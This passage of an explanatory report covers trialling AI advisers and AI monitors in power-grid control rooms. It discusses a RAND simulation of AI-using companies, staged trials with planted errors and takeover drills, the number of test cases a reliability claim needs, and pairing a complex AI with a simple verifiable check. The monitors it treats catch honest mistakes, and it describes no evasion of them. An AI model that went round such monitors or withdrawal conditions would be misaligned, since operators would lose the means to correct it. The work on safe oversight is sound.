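A control room's AI also affects other companies on the same grid. The RAND simulation mentioned in the first section comes from a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted an existing model of generating companies and load aggregators, which manage customers' demand. Generating companies choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much to use. At each step, one company may change its choice. It picks action *a* with a probability proportional to exp[T·u(a)], where u(a) is the company's payoff and T determines how strongly it prefers the best option. It therefore usually chooses well but occasionally chooses badly.

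Companies with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI users of each type. With a few AI users (the paper is inconsistent on whether this means three or six of each type), the combined payoff rose quickly and stayed near its best level. With more, it rose even faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell towards a much worse level.

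RAND's article for general readers attributes the decline to confusion among companies without AI, but the working paper's explanation fits the model better. A company with AI could occasionally make a very large mistake, and the next company to act often could not compensate for it. Companies without AI steadied the system because they could make only small mistakes. Three other advantages of AI did not cause the same decline when tested separately: faster decisions, more reliable communications and choosing the best action more often.

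Restricting companies with AI to small changes also prevented the decline. The combined payoff settled at about −970,000, which was worse than the roughly −15,000 in the runs with few AI users but better than the −4.5 million at the bad level.

The result is tentative. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and their version tests only one decision rule and includes no overloaded lines or cascades. The paper has not gone through formal peer review. The result is a reason to test several companies' AI systems in one simulator before they all go into service, but it does not show that AI makes real grids worse.

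### Five stages of a trial

A utility can increase the AI's authority in stages, moving to the next only when the results justify it.

| Stage | Role of the AI and monitor | What to measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Process recorded data | Unsafe proposals, misses, false alarms | How operators respond |
| Simulation with operators | Advise or act on a simulated grid | Correction rate on planted errors, time to take over | Behaviour on an ordinary shift |
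| Running alongside live operation | Process live data, with their output hidden from operators | Misses and false alarms on live data, late or missing inputs | Whether operators would follow the advice |
| Advice | Show recommendations and warnings | Advice checked, followed and rejected; misses found later; workload | Faults in automatic control |
| Limited authority | Operate a few devices within fixed limits | Misses, unneeded blocks, overrides, time to take over in drills | Performance in rare emergencies |

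*Replay* should use events that the AI did not see in training. When the AI proposes a different action from the operator's, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, so a simulator has to calculate it. Engineers also need to examine a sample of the actions that the monitor did not flag, because otherwise they will not find the ones it should have flagged.

*Simulation with operators* is the first stage that tests all three together. The trial team plants wrong recommendations among correct ones and sometimes makes the monitor fail without warning. The correction rate is the share of planted errors that operators stop. The team must also count the correct recommendations that operators reject, since an operator who rejects everything would have a perfect correction rate.

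Takeover time runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the first effective action. The slowest times matter more than the average. If operators have 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line and take nine minutes on average, one in 20 might still take too long.

Planting errors too often makes operators unusually alert, but measuring the correction rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 planted errors. At a realistic rate of one error per 200 recommendations, that would take 20,000 recommendations. Most trials will have to plant errors more often, so the correction rates they measure will probably be higher than in normal use. Operators' behaviour may also change over months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to design experiments that account for this change.

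Air traffic control offers a model for this stage. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, assess AI agents with a regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers, and expert human instructors help evaluate them. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which controllers can inspect an agent's planned manoeuvres and take over individual aircraft. It warns that numerical scores do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions are appropriate. A utility could similarly ask its trainers to judge an AI on the emergency exercises its operators already do.

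Running the AI and monitor alongside live operation exposes them to real data faults, such as an outdated breaker position. When the AI and the operator disagree, neither has necessarily made an error, so an engineer has to review the disagreement.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory, suggests what to record at the *advice* stage. Control room staff would mark each of the AI's suggestions as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the software would compare every command they give with the AI's recommendations. The plan also includes measures of workload and trust but has no results yet. A person misled by a wrong suggestion would probably mark it as correct, so a utility would need someone else to check a sample.

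Before granting *limited authority*, the utility should write down what would end it. Reasonable conditions for withdrawal include:

- An unsafe action gets past both the monitor and the operator.
- The monitor fails to flag a known unsafe test plan.
- Unneeded blocks cost more than the harm that correct blocks prevent.
- In a drill, an operator takes longer to take over than the grid would allow.
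- The vendor changes the AI, the monitor or their data, in which case the trial returns to replay.

The operator on shift should be able to withdraw the AI's authority without asking a manager. RAND also wants regulators to create "sandboxes" where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid.

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a grid operator, a primary AI and a monitor together, though utilities may have run some privately. A 2025 study by Abbas and colleagues, reviewed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined operators and AI decision support in control rooms, so it covers at least two of the three.

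### How many cases a claim needs

If a system fails with probability *p* in each case, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 percent. This gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A failure here is an unsafe action that reaches the grid despite the monitor and the operator. The last column assumes twelve real emergencies a year.

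| Failure rate below | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Years of real emergencies with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 2,500 |

A control room that receives 20 recommendations a day would collect 3,000 in 150 days, but almost all of them would concern ordinary conditions, so the company would learn little from them about emergencies. If 50 similar companies used the same system and shared their records, they could collect records of 3,000 emergencies in five years, but a single company has to rely on simulation.

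Operators' time limits how many cases the test can include. At 15 minutes per case, 3,000 cases take 750 hours and 30,000 take 7,500. Experienced operators already have little time to mentor newcomers, according to *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*. A utility could run the AI and monitor through millions of cases without operators, but it could test all three together in only a few thousand.

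### Littlewood and Strigini's limits on proof by testing

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the chance that a system that has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50 percent. This argument mainly concerned aircraft systems that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, which no feasible test could demonstrate. A claim of one failure in 1,000 emergencies is much more modest, so the argument does not rule it out.

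Other evidence adds less than one might hope. If a vendor's last nine systems all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives a 10 in 11 chance that the next one will, provided it is similar to the others. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

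Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the fixed system. Retraining an AI can change its behaviour much more widely than a single software fix. A utility that retrains its AI every month would see about one real emergency with each version, and could not simply add up the results from different versions.

Simulation can provide the numbers if several assumptions hold. Littlewood and Rushby consider a test statistically valid only if each kind of case appears as often as it does in real operation and the method for judging the results is sound. The cases also have to be independent, because a thousand small variations on one storm are much weaker evidence than a thousand different emergencies. And operators have to behave in the simulator as they would on shift.

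Suppose the simulator leaves out a type of emergency that makes up 2 percent of real emergencies, and the system fails in a tenth of those cases. These failures alone give a failure rate of 1 in 500, twice the limit that 3,000 perfect results appear to support. Running more cases on the same simulator would not reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then shifts to the test software and the method of judging results. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems, since what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

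*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to support a stronger claim without testing the whole system for centuries. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

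Let p_A be the chance that the complex system, A, fails in a random case. Let p_B be the chance that the simple system, B, is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could cause a dangerous failure. The chance that both fail in a random case is then at most

p_A × p_B

Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be wrong because, as Eckhardt and Lee explained, some cases are hard for both systems. Whether B is perfect, however, does not vary from case to case, so a perfect B will work however hard the case is. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A fails in the next case.

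An added term, C, covers causes that could defeat both, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. If C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the combined failure rate is at most about 2 in 100,000.

On a grid, system A could be the AI and the operator together, because the operator's behaviour depends on the AI's advice. The trial would measure how often they agree on an unsafe action while the monitor is in use, since the monitor may make operators less careful. System B would be a check simple enough for engineers to verify completely, such as a rule that the AI may use only listed devices and change a line's flow by no more than 20 megawatts a minute. Such a rule would limit only the dangers it covers. A full N-1 check covers more, but its software is more complex, so it would be harder to support a claim that it is perfect.

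A learned monitor that misses 10 percent of unsafe actions cannot be system B. It is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and including it in the formula does not lower the calculated risk. The monitor may still reduce the actual risk, but the utility has to show this by testing the combination.

Errors in shared data can also matter more than everything else, as with the physics check earlier. If wrong measurements make both systems fail in 1 of 10,000 cases, C is ten times as large as p_A × p_B in the example above.

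The weakest figure is p_B, because it is a judgment that engineers have little experience in making. A single failure in testing shows that B is imperfect and invalidates the claim. Evidence about one system can also affect an assessor's confidence in the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later adapted the argument to a simple, "quasi-perfect" system in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

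If both figures are uncertain, a utility can multiply their upper limits and add its doubts about each. For example, if it is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 1,000 and 90 percent confident that p_B is below 1 in 100, it can be at least 85 percent confident that the combined rate is below 1 in 100,000. This calculation excludes causes that could make both systems fail.

A check that applies its rule perfectly can still do harm if the rule is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. Its monitoring system treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. The system reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A grid check that rejected sudden changes in flow as bad data might pass every ordinary test, then block the AI's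 response during a cascade. The trial therefore has to include emergencies in which readings that look faulty are correct.
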